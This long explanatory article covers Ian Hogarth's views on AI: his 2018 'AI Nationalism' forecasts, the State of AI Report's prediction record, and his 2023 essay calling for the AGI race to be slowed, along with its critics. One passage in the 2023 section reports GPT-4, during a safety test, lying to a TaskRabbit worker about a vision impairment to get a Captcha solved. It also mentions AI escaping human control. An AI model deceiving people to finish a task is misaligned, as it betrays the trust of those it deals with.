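# Ian Hogarth's views on AI, from "AI Nationalism" to the UK AI Security Institute

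## The 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" and how its predictions turned out

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor and entrepreneur who has written about the politics of artificial intelligence since 2018 and became chair of the UK government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. He studied engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. In 2004, as he recalls on his website, he built an early computer-vision system to classify images of cancer biopsies. After studying Mandarin in Beijing for a year and working in consultancy in Singapore, he and two friends founded Songkick, a service that tells music fans about concerts, in 2007. Songkick later fought an antitrust case against Ticketmaster, and the case settled for $130 million in January 2018. Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian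 Hogarth*, traced Hogarth's interest in how politics, economics and technology interact partly to that lawsuit. By then Hogarth had stepped back from the company. He began investing in AI start-ups in 2014 and had backed about 40 by spring 2019, typically with £5,000 to £10,000 each.

Hogarth's writing uses a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any intellectual task a human can, including producing new scientific knowledge. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

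### A race between states

Hogarth published *AI Nationalism* in June 2018, after trying out its argument on researchers, investors and politicians for nine months. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which states treat AI as a national asset to fund, protect and fight over.

Hogarth gave three reasons why governments would be unable to stay out of AI. First, commercial AI would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested best might become the richest. Second, AI would change warfare through cyberattack, cyberdefence and partly autonomous weapons, so a country that invested early and aggressively might gain military supremacy. Third, more general AI would speed up science itself, which he thought might be the most fundamental reason. His example was a state using its lead in AI to build the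 first workable fusion reactor. He cited nuclear technology and oil as precedents because governments had become the main actors in both fairly quickly.

Only the United States and China had what Hogarth called "domestic champions", world-leading AI companies headquartered at home. He counted seven, including Google and Tencent. Other countries were customers of these companies, and Hogarth shared the investor Kai-Fu Lee's fear that those unable to tax them would become economic dependents of the United States or China. He saw an early sign in Zimbabwe, which had agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to a Chinese start-up in exchange for facial-recognition technology.

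He then listed nine things a government can do to advance its interests in AI:

1. pay for academic research;
2. shape standards and regulation to suit domestic firms;
3. subsidise venture capital;
4. invest directly in important companies;
5. become a major customer of those companies;
6. stop foreigners from buying them;
7. stop foreigners from investing in them;
8. stop them from forming partnerships with foreign firms;
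9. nationalise them.

The list runs roughly from the most common policy of the previous decade to the least common, with the harshest measures at the end. Hogarth expected much more activity at that end of the list within a few years. In particular, he thought politicians would begin to ask whether to block sales of important AI start-ups, or even undo past ones.

### The DeepMind question

He had in mind the sale of DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, after the lab's early success with Atari games but before its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. Hogarth thought DeepMind was arguably the world's most important AI lab, and he found it hard to believe that Britain would not be better off had it stayed independent. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy the lab back.

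Hogarth acknowledged the case for Google's ownership of DeepMind. He wrote that Google had been an excellent parent company, and that an independent DeepMind would have needed close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to do the same work, which would have been hard to raise for a company with no revenue in the investment climate of 2014. But he complained that British politicians could not even raise the question of DeepMind's ownership. Conservative MPs responded to him by citing British Leyland, the carmaker whose state rescue became a byword for failed intervention, while Labour's leaders cared more about nationalising railways.

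No government has tried to reverse DeepMind's sale to Google. Britain's later law on takeovers applies retroactively only to deals completed from November 2020 onward. Google also merged DeepMind with its own Brain research team in 2023, so there is no longer a separate laboratory to buy.

### What he expected and what he wanted

Much of the essay is a forecast that Hogarth did not welcome. He called nationalism a dangerous path. He wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit world body he pictured as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He named OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction, but it set up a profit-making arm the following year.

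In 2018 Hogarth thought it naive to move straight to a world body, so he proposed a stopgap for smaller countries. He called it "AI Patriotism", drawing on George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. He recommended that Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea invest in and protect their own AI companies so that they would have a say when the world settled the rules. He believed that the stronger these countries were in the short run, the more likely a shared AI would be in the long run. He asserted this link more than he argued for it, and a small country with a leading AI company of its own also has something to lose by sharing.

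### The predictions against the record

Scoring the essay's forecasts takes some judgement because few of them have dates, unlike those in the yearly *State of AI Report*, which Hogarth started with the investor Nathan Benaich the same year.

Semiconductors became the main focus of the contest, which Hogarth partly predicted. He called chips arguably the weakest link in China's strategy and noted that China's chip-related imports, at $260 billion a year, had overtaken its spending on oil. But export controls are not among his nine policies, which all concern a state's dealings with its own companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the controls from the blacklisting of Huawei and other firms under the first Trump administration, through the 2022 rules on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, to a January 2025 rule that divided all countries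 into three tiers of access.

US policy then wavered. The second Trump administration dropped the three-tier scheme and in August 2025 let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents. The US tightened controls again on 16 November 2026 with a rule that, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies that run data centres in those five countries are exempt. The rule is a very clear case of AI nationalism in Hogarth's sense,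 since it both restricts a rival and favours domestic companies. Hogarth foresaw where the pressure would fall better than he foresaw the policy instrument.

Hogarth also inferred from the importance of chips that tensions over Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would grow. He was right about the tension over Taiwan, but it is less clear that chips are the cause. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump of "great turbulence" over the island when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump had not yet approved a $14 billion American arms package for Taipei. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, argues that AI has raised the island's importance far more for Washington than for Beijing, whose claim long predates the AI boom. Chinese regulators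 are also considering a ban on local firms' use of overseas chip factories, which would be odd if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its factories. The evidence for Korea is thinner and mostly commercial. In 2025 Washington withdrew the privileged export status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.

The forecast about takeovers has held up best, although the trend had begun before he wrote. His own chronology includes American vetoes of Chinese purchases in 2017 and France's announcement in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need approval. Britain followed with the National Security and Investment Act 2021. By January 2023 ministers had blocked or reversed five deals, according to a review by the law firm HFW, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024). One, vetoed in July 2022, was a licence for vision-sensing technology that the University of Manchester had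 planned to grant to a Beijing company (Paul Hastings, *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds*). In November 2024 the government ordered a Chinese-owned holding company to sell the 80.2% stake in the chip designer FTDI that it had bought three years earlier. The High Court rejected a challenge to the order in July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government's FDI Decisions*).

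The closest match to his DeepMind scenario came from China, where the government ordered the reversal of an American company's takeover of an AI start-up. The start-up, Manus, whose software agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research, had closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta completed its purchase of the company that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In April 2026 China's planning commission issued a one-line statement ordering the parties to unwind the deal, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

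Britain has not taken similar action against an American or Japanese buyer. Hogarth had listed several British companies and asked what the government would do if a foreign giant made a multi-billion-dollar offer for one. "At present, nothing," he answered. Two of those companies have since been sold to foreign buyers. Thoma Bravo, an American software investor, bought the cybersecurity firm Darktrace for $5.3 billion. Sharecast's *Thoma Bravo acquisition of Darktrace clears regulatory hurdles* reported that the deal had met its regulatory and antitrust conditions, and Darktrace (2024) announced its completion on 1 October 2024. SoftBank of Japan bought the chip designer Graphcore in July 2024, and the government approved that sale after a national security review, according to Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon. The government now has the power Hogarth wanted it to have and has used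 it against Chinese buyers, but the loss that troubled him most was to a Californian company.

Graphcore's history is also relevant to Hogarth's wish for an independent DeepMind. The company stayed independent, raised nearly $700 million and reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020, but then sold for less than its investors had put in, according to sources cited in Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Toon blamed the company's size, since its 500 people were competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the same problem. Former employees also blamed poor commercial and technical decisions. One chipmaker is weak evidence about a research lab, but the case suggests that blocking a sale only helps if someone then funds the company.

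Hogarth's forecast that laboratories would "go dark", withholding research to avoid helping malicious actors, came true in the United States within five years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Hogarth had not stressed the commercial motive. He also did not foresee that Chinese companies would release models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone may download. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, rattled Washington and Wall Street in July 2026.

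Hogarth wrongly predicted that domestic antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise", because Washington would care more about its position against China. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, under Donald Trump, who was no softer on China than his successor, Joe Biden. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, though a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of critical essays on government support for AI, describes the Biden years as a turn to aggressive competition policy after decades of inaction. Hogarth's essay also quoted the historian Daniel Yergin on American policy towards the oil majors, which Washington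 championed abroad and attacked at home, sometimes alternating between the two. Washington has treated the technology companies in much the same way, so the comparison was a better guide than Hogarth's prediction.

Two of his broadest claims have not come true. No major government has nationalised a leading AI company, and AI has not become the most important area of government policy, even between the two main rivals, the United States and China. In May 2026 Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in their relations.

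### Who paid for the race

Hogarth cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. States were spending far less. He thought that if they came to see the stakes, as the US government had with the atomic bomb, investment in AI might rise 10- to 100-fold. Applied to McKinsey's estimate, that would be $200 billion to $3 trillion a year.

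Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025 and plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The 2025 total is 13 to 20 times the 2016 figure, and the 2026 total would be 23 to 35 times that figure, so the spending is within Hogarth's range.

The states did not put it there. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) lists Britain's programmes, which include a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund that finances the government's Sovereign AI Unit; a £1.1 billion hardware plan, most of it for a supercomputer due in 2030; and £750 million for another supercomputer in Edinburgh. These three total £2.35 billion, or about $3 billion at $1.30 to the pound. The four companies plan to spend over 200 times as much in 2026 alone. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole Sovereign AI Fund in about eight hours.

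These figures measure different things, so they support only a rough comparison. McKinsey estimated spending on AI specifically, whereas capital spending covers buildings and equipment for every purpose, including Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out most researchers' salaries. The British money is spread over several years, and some of it buys stakes that may earn a return. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation. A fuller count of state money would also include China's. Hogarth, citing Credit Suisse, put the country's semiconductor fund alone at about $140 billion. Still, these discrepancies are too small to account for a gap of two hundred to one. Hogarth was right about the scale of investment, but he expected governments to provide it, and in the West most of it has come from companies.

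The same figures undercut his hope for smaller states. In 2018 the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which was little compared with a national budget, and Hogarth concluded that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the superpowers. As a provocation, he suggested that Britain spend about as much on AI as its £45 billion defence budget. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, now plans to spend well over that in a year. Hazell reports that at London Tech Week in June 2026 an industry panellist took it for granted that Britain would not outspend the big cloud companies and would have to out-strategise them.

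Britain's actions fit the middle of Hogarth's list. The Sovereign AI Fund takes direct stakes in companies, and a £150 million commitment to buy British-made or other new chips in advance makes the state a customer. Officials defend the programme in terms close to "AI Patriotism". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices, without owning every layer of the technology. Hazell defends the programme by pointing to Britain's dependence on foreign AI. By his account, a US export order that month barred foreign nationals from using the two most powerful models of the American AI company Anthropic, which responded by switching them off for all customers worldwide, including British firms.

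### Reception and criticism

Early readers mostly admired the essay. Matt Clifford, a London start-up investor who would later help to organise the government's 2023 AI summit, called it "superb" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, the week it came out. Hogarth had thanked him in the essay for comments. Clifford disagreed with Hogarth about Labour, whose leadership he had heard was open to radical ideas about technology. He also noted that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, had failed, which weakened Hogarth's closing call for something similar. The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) brought the forecast to a wider audience, and Spence (2019), in the *New Statesman* article *The birth of AI nationalism*, judged that it did not seem exaggerated.

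The sharpest criticism came from writers for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of the technology industry. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, Mackereth takes her definition of AI nationalism from Hogarth and attacks the talk of an "arms race" that goes with it. She argues that such talk presents AI as a contest with a single winner, which encourages unsafe development and mutual suspicion. She also argues that it draws on an old Western habit of imagining Asian people as a threat to civilisation, which makes China's mere progress look like aggression. Her main example is a 2021 report by a US national security commission, not Hogarth's essay.

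The essay partly answers Mackereth's criticism. Hogarth wrote that he meant "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on its strength relative to the other. He said that predicting nationalism did not mean approving of it, and he expressed respect and affection for both America and China, having lived in each. These statements address his motives, but they are a weaker answer to her point about effects, because she objects to portraying AI as a contest over relative strength, and he did so while invoking the Manhattan Project and military supremacy. He also believed that a race would speed up AI and bring AGI closer, yet he advised Britain to compete.

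In the executive summary of the AI Now Institute's 2024 collection, Amba Kak quotes Hogarth's question about buying back DeepMind as an example of regret over a lost national champion. The collection's broader objection is that adding new companies to the industry does little for the public while a few companies still decide what AI is for. Hogarth shared some of this worry. He devoted a good part of the essay to tax and inequality, and he hoped that an independent DeepMind would end up as an international non-profit. But most of the policies on his list would support private firms with public money or legal protection, and he did not say what the public should ask for in return.

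## The State of AI Report and the scoring of its predictions

Hogarth made forecasts with deadlines in the yearly *State of AI Report*, which he and Nathan Benaich first published on 29 June 2018. Benaich has a doctorate in cancer research and runs Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI and life-science companies. The report is a slide deck on the past year's research, industry and politics, and it ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The first five editions totalled 934 slides, according to Data Phoenix's *The State of the State of AI Report compiles half a decade* (2023).

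The report's slides on politics follow Hogarth's interests closely. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) headed several of them "AI Nationalism" and noted that Britain, Germany and Japan had recently widened their powers to examine foreign takeovers, as Hogarth's essay of that name had predicted. Hogarth and Benaich's summary of that edition does not mention AI safety. The next edition (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) said that safety was "now top of mind" and gave it a series of slides in the politics section. In 2022 they gave safety its own section and dropped the one on talent.

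Hogarth co-wrote the first five editions, from 2018 to 2022. He still called himself the report's co-author in April 2023, but that October's *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) credits only Benaich and the Air Street Capital team. TIME also named Benaich as that year's compiler and Hogarth as a participant in earlier years. Data Phoenix attributes the change to Hogarth's move to the government taskforce. He therefore helped write five sets of predictions but helped grade only four, because Benaich graded the 2022 set without him.

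### The record

Each of the five editions closes with six to nine predictions. The next edition marks each one "Yes", "No" or "Sort of" and adds a line of evidence. The State of AI Report website now calls these grades hits, misses and partials, and publishes the totals.

| Edition | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
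| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% |
| Total | 39 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 54% |

If a partial counts as half a hit, the overall hit rate rises to 59%. The 30 predictions that Benaich published without Hogarth from 2023 to 2025 have a hit rate of 40%, or 55% with half credit, so their lower hit rate comes mostly from a larger number of partials.

The editions do not attribute individual predictions to either man. By a rough count, ten of the 39 predictions concern geopolitics, takeovers or the control of AI, the subjects Hogarth wrote about on his own. Four of those ten were hits, compared with 17 of the other 29.

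### Takeovers and chips

The 2018 *State of AI Report* predicted that the government of an OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich states) would block "the acquisition of a leading machine learning company" by an American or Chinese technology company. It defined a leading company as one worth more than $100 million. In 2019 Benaich and Hogarth graded the prediction a miss because no such case had occurred. On a slide subtitled "better late than never", *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) changed the grade to "Yes" because Britain, among others, had blocked Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer.

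An outsider would probably accept the first grade and reject the second. The deadline had passed in June 2019, and Arm is a doubtful example of a machine-learning company. Britain also did not formally block the sale. Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned it in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges, as State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* acknowledges. British regulators were still investigating at the time, and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued to stop the deal. The website's current page for *State of AI Report 2018* by Benaich and Hogarth warns that a later event on the same topic does not necessarily satisfy the original prediction. The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still lists the 2018 prediction as a miss.

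On 1 October 2020, less than three weeks after Nvidia announced its $40 billion purchase of Arm, the State of AI Report predicted: "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm." British lawmakers and Arm's co-founder Hermann Hauser had already criticised the deal, according to CNBC's *Tech investors predict Nvidia's $40 billion Arm acquisition will be blocked* (2020). In October 2021 the next State of AI Report graded the prediction "Yes" because the deal had missed its deadline and was under investigation. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, called it only half-right, which was the fairer grade at that point. Nvidia had said from the start that closing would take about 18 months, so failure to close within twelve was almost certain. The prediction that the deal would never close came true four months after the 2021 report had marked it correct.

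The prediction about chips came true, but late. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies would become "an explicit part of the trade war between America and China". The report graded this a miss in 2019 and changed the grade to "Yes" in 2022, citing the American CHIPS Act, which restricts subsidised chipmakers from expanding in China. A better example, already in the 2020 edition, came less than a year after the prediction's deadline, when American sanctions forced TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, to stop taking orders from Huawei in May 2020.

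The State of AI Report says bad timing is the most common reason its predictions failed, and Graphcore is an example. The 2022 report predicted that within a year a high-profile chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its last valuation. SoftBank bought Graphcore for less than half its last valuation, but nine months after the deadline.

### Money for alignment and rules for AGI labs

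Two predictions from 2022 are close to what Hogarth argued the following spring. The first was that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year, as more people saw the risk of letting AI's capabilities run ahead of safety. Benaich graded it a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. *The Calls We Got Right* instead cites the $450 million Anthropic raised in May 2023.

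The grade depends on whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation, because neither explanation of the grade mentions any other organisation. The company said the money would support safety research, but it was also building some of the world's most capable models. By Hogarth's figures, 42% of its staff worked on alignment in 2021, and in April 2023 he wrote that it was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. If Anthropic counts, the prediction carried little risk, because the 2021 edition had already reported that the company had raised $124 million.

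The second prediction was that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs, which handle dangerous pathogens under graded levels of containment. Benaich graded it a miss because he found that calls for regulation had grown but no politician had backed this model. The grade is strict and probably right, but it is hard to check because a single speech by any of the about 1,900 members of the House of Commons, the US Congress and the European Parliament could have made the prediction true.

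### How much the hit rate is worth

The State of AI Report often scored its own predictions generously. In 2018 it predicted that a major research institution would "go dark" because of geopolitical concerns. It counted this as a hit after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk, stopped publishing most of its research and OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2. Both organisations were worried about dangerous or malicious uses of AI rather than geopolitics.

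The State of AI Report also counted three technical predictions as correct on evidence that fell short of them. It predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights, and accepted Microsoft's demonstration that it could train one with up to 32 trillion, although it was unclear whether such a model would be any better than existing ones. It predicted that a small model would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters, but accepted a Google model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth. It also predicted that agents trained by trial and error would use transformers, the design behind modern language models, to outperform humans in "large and rich game environments". Its evidence was one system that had not learned by trial and error and another that played Atari games.

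Regrading these four hits and the one on alignment money as partials would lower the hit rate from 54% to 41%, or from 59% to 53% with half credit for partials. Other readers would draw the line elsewhere, but the published evidence makes regrading possible. State of AI Report concedes that grading involves judgement and says it publishes a justification for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. It also says it never edits a prediction's wording after publication. But its own scorecard shows that the 2024 edition, published after Hogarth's time, broadened a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company to "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit.

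A more basic weakness is that the predictions carry no probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of many events, readers can check whether about 70% of them happen. The report's predictions are plain statements, so a near-certainty earns as much credit as a long shot. One from June 2019 was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. Half the year had already gone, and the highest figure the authors cited was Waymo's 1.45 million. Another prediction, that a Chinese lab would make "a significant research breakthrough", would have been hard to fail. A third was that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion". The authors admitted they were unsure how to evaluate it and gave it a partial score.

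The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular deal, and it could easily score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Some of its predictions do concern unlikely events. The 2020 edition predicted that attention-based networks, the family that includes transformers, would achieve the best results in computer vision, and Google published its influential Vision Transformer paper later in the month that edition came out.

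The only outside benchmark suggests that the 2020 predictions, as a group, were not especially unlikely to come true. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) asked users of the forecasting site how many of that edition's eight predictions Hogarth and Benaich would later mark as true. The median answer of 31 forecasters was four, and half of the forecasts fell between three and five. Hogarth and Benaich marked five as true. The forecasters had some advantage because the question stayed open until the end of December, after DeepMind had announced AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system that fulfilled one of the predictions. They were also predicting the grades Hogarth and Benaich would give, so they could allow for generous grading. A comparison from a single year is too little to show that Hogarth and Benaich forecast better than other well-informed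 people.

### Counting alignment researchers

The report's most influential number may be from the 2021 edition, in which Hogarth and Benaich reported that fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment across seven leading AI organisations. Anthropic had the highest share of its staff on this work, at 42%, followed by "HCAI", apparently the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, at 36%. In his 2023 essay for the *Financial Times*, Hogarth used figures for the two largest labs to argue that the labs were neglecting safety. About 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment, according to Today in the Markets' repost of the essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*.

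The authors described their source only as "primary research" by their own team. They counted long-term alignment research and left out safety work on nearer-term problems, but they did not explain how they decided who qualified. The edition's summary gives a lower figure, fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major labs. The two figures may be compatible, because the seven organisations included academic groups as well as companies. But in the essay Hogarth applied the figure of 100 to "the core AGI labs", which makes the companies' safety effort look larger than it does in the summary.

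The percentages can also mislead because they depend on company size. DeepMind had the largest alignment team of the seven, but its share was low because it employed so many people on other things. Anthropic was new and much smaller. Hogarth was also an investor in Anthropic, as the edition disclosed.

A year later, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) estimated that the large labs had 300 safety researchers and compared this with the earlier figure of under 100. Some of the increase may come from counting "safety" instead of the narrower "long-term alignment". No published count for 2025 or 2026 appears to cover the same organisations using the same definition.

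### The report without Hogarth

Benaich still writes the report with Air Street Capital. The ninth and latest edition, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), returns to Hogarth's old subject of states and AI. It puts the pledges of selected national AI programmes at about $138 billion, less than a fifth of what the four big American technology companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Benaich graded the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses, and made nine new ones for 2027. Some are fairly precise, such as the prediction that a leading lab's complete model weights will be stolen in an AI-led cyberattack. Another is listed on the scorecard only as "AGI 2027", without a definition of AGI.

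## The 2023 essay calling for the AI race to be slowed, and its critics

Hogarth argued in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that governments and companies should slow the race he had forecast in 2018. The *Financial Times* published the essay on 13 April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4 and six months after he finished his last edition of the *State of AI Report*. Today in the Markets later reposted the full text. When he wrote the essay, Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and he counted himself among the people racing to build AGI.

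### The argument

The essay opens at a dinner in London in February 2023, where Hogarth asked a prominent AI researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the man replied. Hogarth wrote that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He went home angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

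Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI was too bland for what it described, so he called it "God-like AI", by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He said that no such system existed yet, but that one could escape human control and make humanity obsolete or extinct. This goes further than the definition of AGI he gave a few paragraphs earlier, because a machine that matches people at every task would not necessarily be beyond their control. He acknowledged that the idea was contentious, writing that much of the debate came down to how soon AGI would arrive and whether it would be God-like or only "human level".

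Hogarth attributed the speed of progress mainly to computing power. A table in the essay shows the compute used to train the largest model rising a hundred-million-fold, from 10^16 in 2012 to 10^24 in 2022. The table gives the unit as floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed. Training compute is a total, so the figures only make sense as numbers of operations, but the error does not affect the ratio.

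Hogarth wrote that developers grow AI systems more than they program them, and that abilities can jump when a model gets ten times more compute or data. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. He also saw signs of deception. In a safety test before GPT-4's release, researchers had the model ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The test showed that a model could lie to complete a task people had set it, but not that it would pursue aims of its own.

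Hogarth called alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem" and argued that far too few people were working on it, citing staff figures from the 2021 *State of AI Report*. Companies had learned to hide some bad behaviour from the public some of the time, but determined testers kept getting past the safeguards. He contrasted this with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when physicists understood enough to show beforehand that the explosion almost certainly would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model. To illustrate the worst case, he borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The system invents a catalyst that meets every stated condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

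Hogarth thought the companies kept going despite such risks because their leaders believed success would be hugely good for humanity, had persuaded themselves that it would be better if their own organisation got there first, and wanted a place in history. Growing investment also sped them up. In 2012 DeepMind was the only AGI start-up and had raised $23 million. By 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. He thought many leaders would welcome governments stepping in, because they privately admitted they had no way to slow down together.

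### What he proposed

Hogarth wanted governments to regulate AI in two ways, both modelled on the regulation of biology. They would treat work on God-like AI like gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which need clinical trials and a regulator's approval. His claim that gain-of-function research is subject to strict international regulation is overstated. No treaty deals specifically with it, and the American moratorium that began in 2014 paused federal funding for it.

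He illustrated the stricter regime with a thought experiment he called "The Island". Experts would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure site that was "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and companies could sell the results "off-island" only once the systems were provably safe. He cited Cern as a precedent, saying the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva had taken the profit motive out of its field for almost 70 years. Cern is a good model for shared funding but a poor one for the rest of the plan, since it publishes its results and rival accelerators are legal.

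His other proposals were more immediate:

- Governments should regulate access to the most advanced chips during 2023, before the labs used new hardware to train their next models.
- Legislators should question AI leaders under oath about when they expected God-like AI, what security problems their tests had found and how confident they were of solving alignment. Independent experts should cross-examine them.
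- The leading labs should coordinate more closely or merge. OpenAI's charter already expressed a willingness to "merge and assist" another project, and Hogarth thought the time had come.
- Employees of the labs should put the same questions to their own bosses.

Hogarth also said he would keep investing in start-ups working on safety or narrowly useful AI, but could "no longer invest in those that further contribute to this dangerous race". He still held his small stake in Anthropic, and said he would support a plan to turn it and its rivals into a Cern-like organisation.

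He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Hogarth called the letter "a valuable first step". Its demand was much milder than his own, which had no time limit and would have made most AGI research a crime.

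### Replies to the essay and replies to the letter

Most of the criticism that spring was aimed at the pause letter, including some that is often associated with Hogarth's essay. Hogarth reported that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, mocked the letter on Twitter and called people with such fears "doomers". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, who said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

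Direct replies to the essay were fewer and friendlier. In a tweet collected by upcarta, Rainer Kattel, an economist of innovation, called its case for a Cern for AI "very convincing". Matt Clifford again recommended Hogarth's work, and Longreads called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying". In the *Financial Times* itself, John Thornhill called the Cern proposal a smart idea in his column *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*.

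Eight months later, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the most developed criticism to mention the essay by name, in testimony to a US Senate forum. Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which she said used religious language to polarise the debate and cast scientists as reckless. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that Cern's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research over that fear.

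Omaar's point about language is fair. Hogarth chose the phrase for its emotional force, and it takes for granted how powerful AGI would be. The collider comparison helps her case less, because physicists had theories they could use to examine the black-hole scenario, as they had for the atomic bomb. Hogarth's complaint was that AI has no such theories. Omaar did not dismiss the risk, and she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would define AGI, test for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it.

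### How near AGI is

Soon after the essay appeared, an investor who writes as kai1527427 criticised it point by point in *Artificial Intelligence*. One objection was that Hogarth had treated AGI as a matter of time when many experts still doubted that it was possible. Brookings later published a narrower sceptical argument, that society must eventually deal with existential risk but that AI companies are not close to a system that could threaten humanity.

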